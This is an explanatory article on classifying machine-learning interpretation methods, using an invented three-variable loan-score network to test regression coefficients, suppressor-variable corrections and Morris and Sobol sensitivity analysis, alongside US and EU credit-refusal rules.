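# Model-specific and model-agnostic interpretation methods: how they are classified and what each is good for

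## The two distinctions and a small example model

Interpretation methods for machine learning are techniques for finding out how a trained model turns inputs into outputs, in terms a person can follow. They range from reading the weights in a simple formula to generating the image that most strongly activates one unit of an image-recognition network. Researchers commonly sort them by whether they work on any model or only on one kind, and by whether they describe the whole model or a single prediction. A third distinction, often used with these, is whether the model's developers made it readable from the start or somebody analysed it afterwards. The vocabulary is settled enough that *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) still sorts methods by the same three distinctions.

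### What a trained model is

A model in this sense is a function that takes the values of some input variables (a person's income, the floor area of a flat, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and returns an output, usually a number such as a price or a probability. The function contains numbers called parameters, which a learning algorithm adjusts until the model's outputs come close to the known answers for many examples. In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the input variables, and the parameters are the weights. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "is the floor area above 80 square metres?", and its parameters include the cut-off at each branch. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of small units, or neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of what it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to the result.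 One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, points out that no human can trace them all.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* explains that a model usually produces an output and a separate rule uses it to make the decision. A spam filter, for instance, discards a message when the predicted probability of spam passes some threshold. Credit scoring can work the same way. The separation matters for interpretation because an input variable can raise a score without ever changing a decision.

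Training checks only whether a model's outputs match known answers. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on these pictures may label everything orange a basketball, and it will do well on any test set in which only basketballs are orange.

### Why people want to interpret a model

Measuring accuracy requires only the predictions and the correct answers. Lipton argues that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that accuracy measures leave out. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* lists three such aims: improving the model, justifying the model or its predictions, and discovering something.

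Improving a model often means finding a shortcut it has learned. In Molnar's best-known case, a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma, although asthma is a known risk factor. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no input variable for that treatment. Its predictions matched the records well enough, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the care that had kept asthma patients alive. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had trained a model whose parts they could read. The *Introduction* to Molnar's book also describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which did not hurt its score on the test pictures.

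The law sometimes requires a decision to be justified, and lending is the standard example. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders who generate these statements automatically call them "reason codes", according to O'Reilly's *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*.

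A short list of variable names can satisfy the American rule, but European law requires some account of how the variables worked. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, but telling the customer to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result might.

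The third aim, discovery, can concern the model or the world, and the two are easy to confuse. Molnar cites researchers who trained a model to predict almond yields and then used interpretation methods to see how fertiliser affected the prediction. Fertiliser may not affect the almonds themselves in the same way. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, even though wetting the ground does not cause rain. An interpretation can correctly show that a model relies on wet ground and still mislead anyone who reads it as a claim about causes.

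### Model-agnostic and model-specific

A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, from a short formula to a large neural network. For example, a bank employee can enter the same application twice, with a higher income the second time, and compare the two scores. People call a model treated this way a black box.

A model-specific method relies on the internal parts of one kind of model. For example, the weight on floor area in a house-price formula shows how much each extra square metre adds to the price, but this method can't be used on a model that has no such weight. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives the weights of a linear model and the cut-offs of a decision tree as its two examples.

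*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the main case for the model-agnostic approach. A developer who does not need to read the model's parts can use whatever model predicts best, replace it later without teaching its users a new kind of explanation, and compare two models using the same kind of explanation. The explanation can also use different units from the model. For example, many language systems turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but a model-agnostic method can still explain their predictions in terms of words. Ribeiro and his co-authors concede that some settings may require an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may then be unacceptable.

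*Transparent AI* (2025) describes model-specific techniques as generally more precise. That seems right for questions about how a model works internally, but doubtful as a general ranking. Varying only the inputs can show what a model does on the cases tried, but not which part of it is responsible. Examining the parts can show that if they mean something on their own, but in a large network a single weight rarely does.

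### Global and local

A global method describes a model's behaviour as a whole, or on average over a dataset. For a house-price model, it might show that larger flats get higher valuations. A local method describes one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input. It might show that a particular flat got a low valuation because it is on a busy road.

Understanding a model "as a whole" is demanding if taken literally. On the strictest standard Lipton discusses, a person should be able to hold the entire model in mind and step through every calculation in reasonable time. In *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of his book, Molnar doubts that anyone can picture even a linear model with five input variables. So in practice, most global methods describe averages or one part of the model at a time.

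Local methods have an easier task because a model's behaviour near one case can be simpler than its behaviour overall. Molnar gives the example of a 100-square-metre apartment. Price may not rise in a straight line with size across the whole market, but it may come close to doing so between 90 and 110 square metres. However, a local description may not hold for other cases. Ribeiro and his co-authors warn that a flexible model may use the same variable in different ways depending on the others, so two correct local explanations can appear to contradict each other.

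Which of the two someone needs depends on the task. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) contrast a doctor who must diagnose one patient with an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. The refused borrower, like the doctor, needs to understand a single case, while the bank's auditor, like the engineer, mostly needs to understand the model's overall behavior.

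The question of scope is independent of the question of access, so methods exist in all four combinations:

| | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Shuffle one input variable's values among all the cases and measure how much the model's error grows | Add up how much each variable's branches help to separate the classes across all the trees in a model |
| **Local** | Find a change to one applicant's data that would reverse the decision | Use a network's internal gradients to mark the pixels that most affect the label of one image |

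### Post hoc and interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design if its developers restricted training to a form that people can read, such as a short linear formula or a small tree. For example, FICO, the American credit-score company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. A post hoc method is applied after training, to a model that nobody restricted to make it readable. A bank that trained a large neural network for accuracy and then wanted to explain the model's refusals would need a post hoc method. Other writers use "intrinsic", "ante hoc" or "pre-hoc" for interpretability by design.

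Murdoch and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Restricting the model's form improves descriptive accuracy but sometimes reduces predictive accuracy. Post hoc methods don't change the predictions, but their description of the model may be wrong. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend readable models when the underlying relationship is fairly simple and post hoc methods when it is not.

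*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) observes that model-agnostic methods are usually post hoc, since they need a finished model to query. Model-specific methods can be intrinsic or post hoc, and researchers disagree about how to classify some methods.

### Four families of method

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl sort methods by whether the analyst examines the model's own components, its response to changed inputs, or a simpler model that stands in for it. Simple formulas and neural networks have very different components, and treating them separately gives four families.

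- **Regression coefficients** are the weights in a linear formula, which an analyst reads as the effect of each input variable on the output.
- **Sensitivity analysis** means changing a model's inputs and measuring how its output changes.
- **Surrogate models** are simple models trained to reproduce a complex model's outputs and then read in its place; their fidelity is how closely their outputs match those of the original.
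- **Maximum activation analysis** means finding or generating the inputs that make a chosen part of a model respond most strongly, in order to identify its learned feature, the pattern that a neuron or a combination of neurons has come to respond to.

Coefficients and maximum activation analysis are model-specific because each depends on parts that other models lack. Sensitivity analysis is mostly model-agnostic. Surrogates mix the two approaches, because building one requires only the original model's inputs and outputs, but the analyst then reads the surrogate's own components.

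### The loan-score model

Interpretations are harder to check than predictions. We can compare a prediction with the right answer in the data, but, as Molnar and colleagues note, nobody knows what the correct explanation of a complex model looks like. If a model is small enough to read in full, we can compare a method's output with what the model does.

The loan-score model is an invented example of that size. It has three yes/no input variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady job (J), savings (S) and clean payment record (P). A single hidden unit, "hidden" because it sits between the inputs and the output, computes

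h = max(0, S + P − 1)

With both savings and a clean record, the sum inside the brackets is 1 and so h is 1. With only one of them the sum is 0, and with neither it is −1, which the maximum raises to 0. The unit therefore responds only when S and P are both 1. The output is

score = 2J + 4h

and the bank approves a loan at a score of 4 or more. This is a very small neural network, with the job variable going straight to the output. Its parameters are the weights and the −1 inside the brackets; the threshold of 4 belongs to the decision rule.

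Three yes/no variables allow eight possible applicants:

| Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Clean payment record (P) | h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Approved |

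We assume that all eight are equally common. The scores add up to 16, so the average is 2. Assuming equal frequency keeps the arithmetic easy, but it also makes the three variables independent, which real variables seldom are. For example, people with savings probably pay their bills on time more often than people without.

A steady job adds 2 points whatever the other values are. Savings add 4 points only if the payment record is clean, and a clean record likewise adds 4 points only if the applicant has savings. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input variable depends on the value of another. A steady job raises the score but never changes a decision, because both approved applicants have h = 1, which is enough to pass the threshold without a job.

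These parameters were not fitted to real loans, so the example can show whether a method describes the model correctly, which Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, but not whether the model's predictions about borrowers are correct.

The test case for the local methods is the applicant with a steady job and savings but no clean payment record (J = 1, S = 1, P = 0). Here h = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, the score is 2, which is the average, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant's savings add nothing to this score, but they would if the payment record were clean. A good explanation of the refusal has to convey both facts.

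## Regression coefficients, from the early nineteenth century

The oldest of the four families comes from astronomy. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a book on the orbits of comets. Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own account in 1809 and said he had used the method since 1795. Molnar and colleagues begin their history of interpretable machine learning with these two and the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet.

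Astronomers had more observations than they needed to fix an orbit, and the observations never quite agreed. Least squares chooses the parameters that make the sum of the squared differences between predictions and observations as small as possible. In linear regression the prediction has the form

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the input variables, b₀ is a constant and the other b's are the coefficients, or weights.

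### Reading a coefficient

A coefficient is the change in the prediction when one input variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If floor area has a coefficient of 3,000 in a house-price formula, an extra square metre adds 3,000 to the predicted price of any house. The coefficient therefore describes both the whole model (globally) and each prediction (locally), which is rare among interpretation methods.

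The size of a coefficient depends on the units. If floor area were measured in square feet, the 3,000 would shrink to about 279, but the predictions would stay the same. Analysts who want to compare coefficients therefore often standardise the input variables first, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that people then read the coefficients as a simple measure of importance.

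A standardised coefficient depends on the population as well as the formula. In the loan-score model, a steady job is worth 2 points. If half of all applicants have one, the standard deviation of J is 0.5 and the standardised coefficient is 1 point. If only a tenth have one, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standardised coefficient drops to 0.6, although the bank still awards 2 points for a steady job.

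Interpreting a logistic regression coefficient takes one more step, because the model's weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds. Raising an input variable by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its coefficient, a factor known as the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a 20 per cent chance of default to 33 per cent and a 1 per cent chance to about 2 per cent. An odds ratio of 2 therefore means roughly "twice as likely" only when the outcome is rare.

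### A regression on the eight loan scores

Suppose an analyst has the table of eight applicants and their scores but not the formula behind them. Least squares gives

score ≈ −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P

The squared errors add up to 8, and the squared differences between the scores and their average add up to 32. R-squared, the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, is 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. Many analysts would accept that fit and conclude that a steady job, savings and a clean payment record matter equally.

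The coefficient for the job is exactly right. The coefficient for savings is 2, the average of the 4 points they add with a clean record and the 0 they add without one, although no applicant gains 2 points from savings. The formula gives the refused applicant with a job and savings 3 points, including 2 for savings, but the real score would be 2 with or without them. It also gives 3 points to the applicant with savings and a clean record but no job, whom the real model approves with 4.

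The analyst can add the product S × P as a fourth input, equal to 1 only for applicants with both savings and a clean record. The fit is then perfect, and the coefficients for savings and payment record fall to zero:

| Formula | J | S | P | S × P | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 0.75 |
| With the product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| With the product, coding yes as +½ and no as −½ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

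*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains that when a formula contains a product of two variables, the coefficient of either variable alone is its effect only when the other equals zero. In the second row, zero means no clean record, and savings add nothing without one, so the coefficient of savings is zero. Somebody who read only the single-variable coefficients in that row would wrongly conclude that savings never matter. In the third row, zero lies halfway between yes and no, so the coefficient is again the average effect of 2. The two rows give identical predictions. Westreich and Greenland recommend choosing a zero that occurs in the data, for example by measuring age as a difference from 40, because few readers want to know an effect at age zero.

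A coefficient's meaning thus depends on which other terms are in the formula, and even on how the analyst coded them. It is easy to picture changing J, S or P with the other inputs fixed, but S × P cannot change while S and P both stay fixed.

### Shorter formulas and curved ones

Later statisticians extended linear regression while trying to keep it readable. The lasso shortens formulas that have too many terms by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A variable stays in the formula only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Many coefficients become exactly zero, so the reader has fewer to consider.

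Generalised additive models deal with effects that are not straight lines. They replace each coefficient with a function of one variable:

prediction = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function can be a straight line or a spline (a smooth curve joined from simple pieces), as *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) describes. The reader looks at a graph for each variable instead of a single number. The graph for age, for example, might show the risk of death staying flat until 50 and then climbing steeply.

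Curves alone would not help with the loan scores. A yes/no variable has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so the best additive model is still −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P. But an additive model can also include functions of two variables, and adding one for savings and payment record together would make the fit perfect. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that a reader can still view such a function as a heatmap, and that models with one- and two-variable functions reach state-of-the-art accuracy on many tabular datasets. Keeping a model readable therefore often sacrifices little accuracy on tabular data, though this is little evidence about images or text.

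Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when every part of it can be drawn. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) analyses how much computation different kinds of explanation require. For additive models, the amount required depends heavily on the kind of values the inputs can take, which is not true of decision trees or neural networks.

### Reason codes in lending

American lenders that use a weighted sum can almost automatically produce the reasons they must give for refusing a loan. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, FICO's inputs include yes/no variables for ranges of quantities such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, so each range carries its own points. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likens generalised additive models to these scorecards.

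The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to turn points into reasons. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

If a bank used −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P as its scorecard, it could find the reason for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points with the averages, which are 1 each for job, savings and payment record. Our refused applicant has 2 points for the job, 2 for savings and 0 for the payment record, so the reason is the payment record. This happens to be correct for the real model too.

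The real loan-score model is more awkward because savings and payment record have no separate points, but the bank could treat them as one factor worth 4h. Compared with all applicants, someone who has savings but neither a job nor a clean record is 1 point short on both the job and the combined factor. "No steady job" therefore ties as the main reason for refusal, even though getting a job would not change the decision. Compared with the applicant who passes with exactly 4 points, and who also has no job, the same person is 4 points short on the combined factor but not short on the job. Comparing with people who barely passed gives the more useful reason here, but the commentary permits either comparison.

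Reason codes also depend on monotonicity, which means that raising an input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. "Too many late payments" is a sensible reason only if fewer late payments would never lower the score. Linear formulas are monotonic by construction. The O'Reilly article describes them as the standard choice in regulated industries for decades, even though they are usually a couple of points less accurate. It also says developers can constrain some non-linear models to be monotonic and still produce reason codes. The loan-score model, for example, is non-linear but monotonic, because a "yes" never lowers a score.

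The American duty to give reasons for refusals has survived two recent changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with reasons for refusals based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a second circular on giving reasons, 2023-03, withdrawn the same day. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, which contains the duty. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments, in force since 21 July 2026, remove liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns reasons for refusal.

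In late August 2026 the CFPB's commentary still contained this duty, which covers even factors whose connection with creditworthiness the applicant might not see. Under the regulation, a lender can't just say that the score was too low. The withdrawn circular gave guidance on the duty but did not create it, so a lender with a complicated model still has to find specific reasons.

### Whether coefficients explain themselves

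In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, despite their reputation for needing no further explanation, and that the comparison depends on what people want to understand. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a single best solution, and they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. But a linear model often matches a network's accuracy only after its developers have built many elaborate inputs by hand, and a weight on an obscure quantity means little to a reader. A network may work from raw inputs that anyone would recognise.

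This objection is fair for linear models with hundreds of constructed inputs, but it is weaker when experts choose a few meaningful ones. Sharma and colleagues cite difficult physics problems where expert knowledge let linear models perform as well as deep networks.

Even meaningful inputs cause trouble when they overlap. Suppose that in a bank's past data everybody with savings also had a clean payment record, and nobody without savings did. Then S and P are always equal, and each of these formulas fits the loan scores perfectly:

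- 2J + 4S
- 2J + 4P
- 2J + 2S + 2P
- 2J + 10S − 6P

The past data favour neither 2J + 4S nor 2J + 4P, but the two formulas explain the scores differently and give different results for new cases. For our refused applicant, who has savings but no clean record, the first gives 6 points and an approval, while the second gives 2 points and a refusal.

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem that different formulas can fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 input variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have close to the smallest error. Reading the most accurate formula's coefficients as the only explanation ignores the others that fit nearly as well.

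Real inputs are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. If two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of their difference is only about a two-hundredth of the variance of their sum. The data then determine the total of the two weights much more precisely than the split between them. One sample may give weights of 5 and −3, and the next −2 and 4. Sharma and colleagues generalised this reasoning to many inputs and tested it on a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials, with 81 inputs built from properties such as atomic mass and radius. They found that the weights varied strongly from sample to sample, and that physically similar inputs received weights of opposite signs. Such patterns can appear even when the model predicts new cases well, so accurate predictions don't show that the weights are reliable.

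Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, makes the weights more stable. In the loan example it would favour 2J + 2S + 2P, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. The penalty, not the data, produces this sensible-looking result. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn that changing the strength of the penalty can change the pattern of weights while hardly affecting accuracy. The lasso would not resolve the ambiguity either, since it penalises 4S, 4P and 2S + 2P equally.

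A coefficient can even change sign when the inputs overlap only slightly. For two standardised inputs, the sign of the first coefficient is the sign of

r₁ − r₁₂r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the inputs' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If these are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is −0.05, so an input that rises with the outcome gets a negative weight. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a regression with two predictors, a phrase's frequency and its predictability. The usual warning measure, the variance inflation factor, was only 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The measure takes no account of how the predictors relate to the outcome, so it cannot show which coefficients are at risk.

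### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all those coefficients as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researchers include them in the regression to compare people of the same age and smoking habits. If those are the only common causes and the formula has the right form, the coefficient for HIV is the total effect of infection on the log odds of stroke. The smoking coefficient is only a partial effect. Because the regression holds HIV status fixed, it leaves out any effect smoking has on stroke by making HIV infection more likely. Readers who see the two coefficients side by side in a table may therefore compare a total effect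 with a partial one.

The problem gets worse if something unmeasured, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains valid, because comparing people with the same smoking habits also blocks poverty's influence on it. The smoking coefficient, however, now includes some of the effect of poverty. The age coefficient is also biased. If both age and poverty make people more likely to smoke, then younger smokers are more likely to be poor than older ones, so comparing smokers of different ages also compares people of different wealth.

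*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, recommends interpreting only the coefficient of the treatment or exposure under study and says the others are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland prefer a separate model for each effect of interest, each adjusted for its own set of variables. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that one model cannot be relied on to estimate every effect, because all its coefficients share the same adjustments, and an adjustment that is right for one variable may be wrong for another.

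In Lipton's shorter example, the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because the people at greatest risk are the most likely to get vaccinated. The coefficient correctly describes the formula but not the causes of flu, just as wet ground can help predict tomorrow's weather without causing it.

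### Suppressor variables

An input can earn a large weight without carrying any information about the outcome by itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a two-line example. One sensor on the head records a brain signal y mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

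x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting cancels the disturbance, so the best predictor of y is x₁ − x₂, with weights 1 and −1. A researcher who took large weights as evidence of brain activity would conclude that both sensors pick up the signal, although x₂ contains none of it. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on a map of such weights to decide where to cut.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a weight even though the disease is equally common at all ages. A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight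 of the informative one.

Their remedy is to turn the question round. The weights describe how to combine the sensors to recover the signal, and Haufe and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the recovered signal appears in each sensor. They call the result an activation pattern. For a model with a single output ŷ, the entry for sensor j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where the covariance measures how far the sensor and the output rise and fall together. In the example ŷ equals y, and the disturbance is unrelated to it. The covariance of x₁ with ŷ is therefore the variance of y, and the covariance of x₂ with ŷ is zero. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in the first sensor alone.

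Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 sensors and a known signal that made up a tenth of the recording. The patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal. For the weights, the correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The misleading weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. The lasso did not remove them, because the model cannot predict well without the suppressor.

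Brain researchers still use the remedy. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. The latter study keeps only the size of each entry because class labels, penalties and correlations between sources can all influence the sign. Haufe and colleagues are less cautious and read the sign as the direction of the effect.

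*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines several ways to remove suppressors before training by making the inputs uncorrelated. In a two-input example, only one of them, partial regression, kept the suppressor from influencing the best possible classifier. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem also affects common methods for explaining more complex, non-linear models.

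The weights still describe the model correctly. In x₁ − x₂, the −1 means that raising x₂ while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs the weight, since the pattern's zero would wrongly suggest that the failure is harmless. The pattern suits a researcher who wants to know where the signal is.

For ordinary least squares, a pattern is also limited to describing how each input relates to the true outcome on its own, because each input's covariance with the output equals its covariance with that outcome. An outcome that depends on whether two coins match, for example, shows no relation to either coin separately. In the loan-score model, J, S and P each have a covariance of 0.5 with the score, so the pattern makes them look equal, as the first regression did.

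Looking at each input alone can also hide a real effect. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* analyses an example in which half the patients die whether or not they receive a treatment, yet a link between treatment and death appears once the regression includes sex. Sex influences both who gets treated and who dies, so the regression coefficient is the better guide and the zero covariance is misleading. The reverse was true in the sensor example. Both examples involve the same arithmetic, in which an input uncorrelated with the outcome receives a weight once another input is added to the formula.

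Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that only causal knowledge can separate such cases. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both the carbohydrates and the disease raise blood glucose. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 units of glucose, so a linear regression that predicts diabetes from carbohydrate intake and blood glucose gives carbohydrate a weight of −0.4 times the weight on glucose. The weight is negative because a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading, not because it protects against diabetes, as a naive reading would suggest.

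Martin and Haufe propose measuring how informative carbohydrate intake would be about diabetes if somebody set the glucose level directly instead of observing it. Their measure gives carbohydrate no importance in this example and, unlike the activation pattern, can still account for inputs that matter only in combination. However, it requires a causal diagram, which generally cannot be derived from the model's training data.

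## Sensitivity analysis, from engineering models to machine learning

Coefficients help only when there is a formula to read. Engineers who simulate floods, aircraft or nuclear plants work with computer programs instead, and a single run can take from half an hour to several days. To find out which inputs matter, they change some of them, rerun the program and compare the outputs. This doesn't require understanding the program's code, so machine-learning researchers could later use the same approach on trained models.

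According to *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, as computers became more widely available. The European Union now requires sensitivity analysis in assessments of its policies.

According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014), the first approach to sensitivity analysis was local. The analyst sets every input to a typical value, changes one slightly and measures how steeply the output rises or falls. The result can depend heavily on the starting point. In the loan-score model, an applicant with no job, no savings and no clean payment record gains nothing from savings alone or from a clean record alone. An analyst who started from this applicant and changed one input at a time would conclude that only the job matters.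 From the late 1980s, statisticians developed methods that cover the whole range of the inputs.

### Morris screening

Max Morris proposed the simplest of these methods in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It still changes one input at a time, but from many random starting points:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few levels, so that the possible combinations form a grid.
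2. Choose a random point on the grid and run the model.
3. Move one input by a fixed step Δ, run the model again and record the elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by Δ. Then move the next input, until each has moved once.
4. Repeat from other random points, usually 4 to 10 in all.

For each input j, the analyst then calculates μ*ⱼ, the average absolute value of its elementary effects, and σⱼ, the standard deviation of those effects with their signs kept. Using absolute values in μ* stops rises and falls from cancelling. A large μ* means the input matters. A small σ means it has much the same effect everywhere, as in a linear formula. A large σ means its effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs, but doesn't distinguish between the two.

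In the loan-score model, each input has two levels and Δ is 1. A steady job always adds 2 points, so its μ* is 2 and its σ is 0. Savings add 4 points or nothing, equally often, so their μ* and σ are both 2, and the payment record has the same values. The averages match the coefficients of the three-input regression, which made the inputs look alike, but the standard deviations distinguish the job from the other two. Since a yes/no input cannot have a curved effect, the σ of 2 must come from an interaction, although the method does not show which input each one interacts with.

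Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate the method on a short formula for how far a river will rise above a dyke. The formula has eight inputs, including the flow rate, the roughness of the river bed and the height of the dyke. Five starting points took 5 × (8 + 1) = 45 runs. The runs showed that the river's length, width and upstream level had no influence on the flooding or its cost, so the analysts fixed these at typical values and studied the other five in more detail.

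### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ asked how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. He published his answer in Russian in 1990, and the standard account is Sobol′ (2001), *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. The first-order index of an input xⱼ is

Var(E[f | xⱼ]) / Var(f)

where f is the output and E[f | xⱼ] is its average at a given value of xⱼ. The loan scores have a variance of 4. Applicants without savings score 1 on average and applicants with savings score 3, and these two averages have a variance of 1. The first-order index of savings is therefore 1/4. The job and the payment record also get 1/4 each.

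The three indices add up to 3/4, which is the R-squared of the three-input regression. The interaction between savings and payment record accounts for the remaining quarter. To calculate it, we take the average score for each combination of S and P, which is 5 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. These four averages have a variance of 3. Subtracting 1 for savings alone and 1 for the payment record alone leaves 1, which is a quarter of the total variance.

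An input's total index is its first-order index plus the indices of every interaction it takes part in. The totals are 1/4 for the job and 1/2 each for savings and payment record. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards the totals of both its inputs. Comparing the first-order and total indices is useful because some inputs matter only in combination with others. If the output depends on whether two coins match, each coin has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

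Sobol′ considered the indices themselves fairly obvious and thought his main advance was a way to estimate them from a model's outputs alone. For the total index, the analyst draws a random set of inputs, runs the model, redraws only xⱼ and runs it again. After many repetitions,

total index of xⱼ = ½ × average of (change in output)² / Var(f)

Redrawing J in the loan-score model gives a different value half the time, and the score then changes by 2, so the average squared change is ½ × 4 = 2. Redrawing S also gives a different value half the time, but the score changes only if the payment record is clean, and then by 4. The average squared change is therefore ½ × ½ × 16 = 4, and it is also 4 for P. Halving these averages and dividing by the variance of 4 gives 1/4 for J and 1/2 for both S and P, as before.

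The main drawback of Sobol indices is the number of model runs they require. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10 per cent can take 10,000 runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a figure of 14,000 runs or more for a model with 12 inputs, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis needs. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) reports that Sobol indices are widely regarded as the gold standard but uses Morris screening as a compromise that takes less computation.

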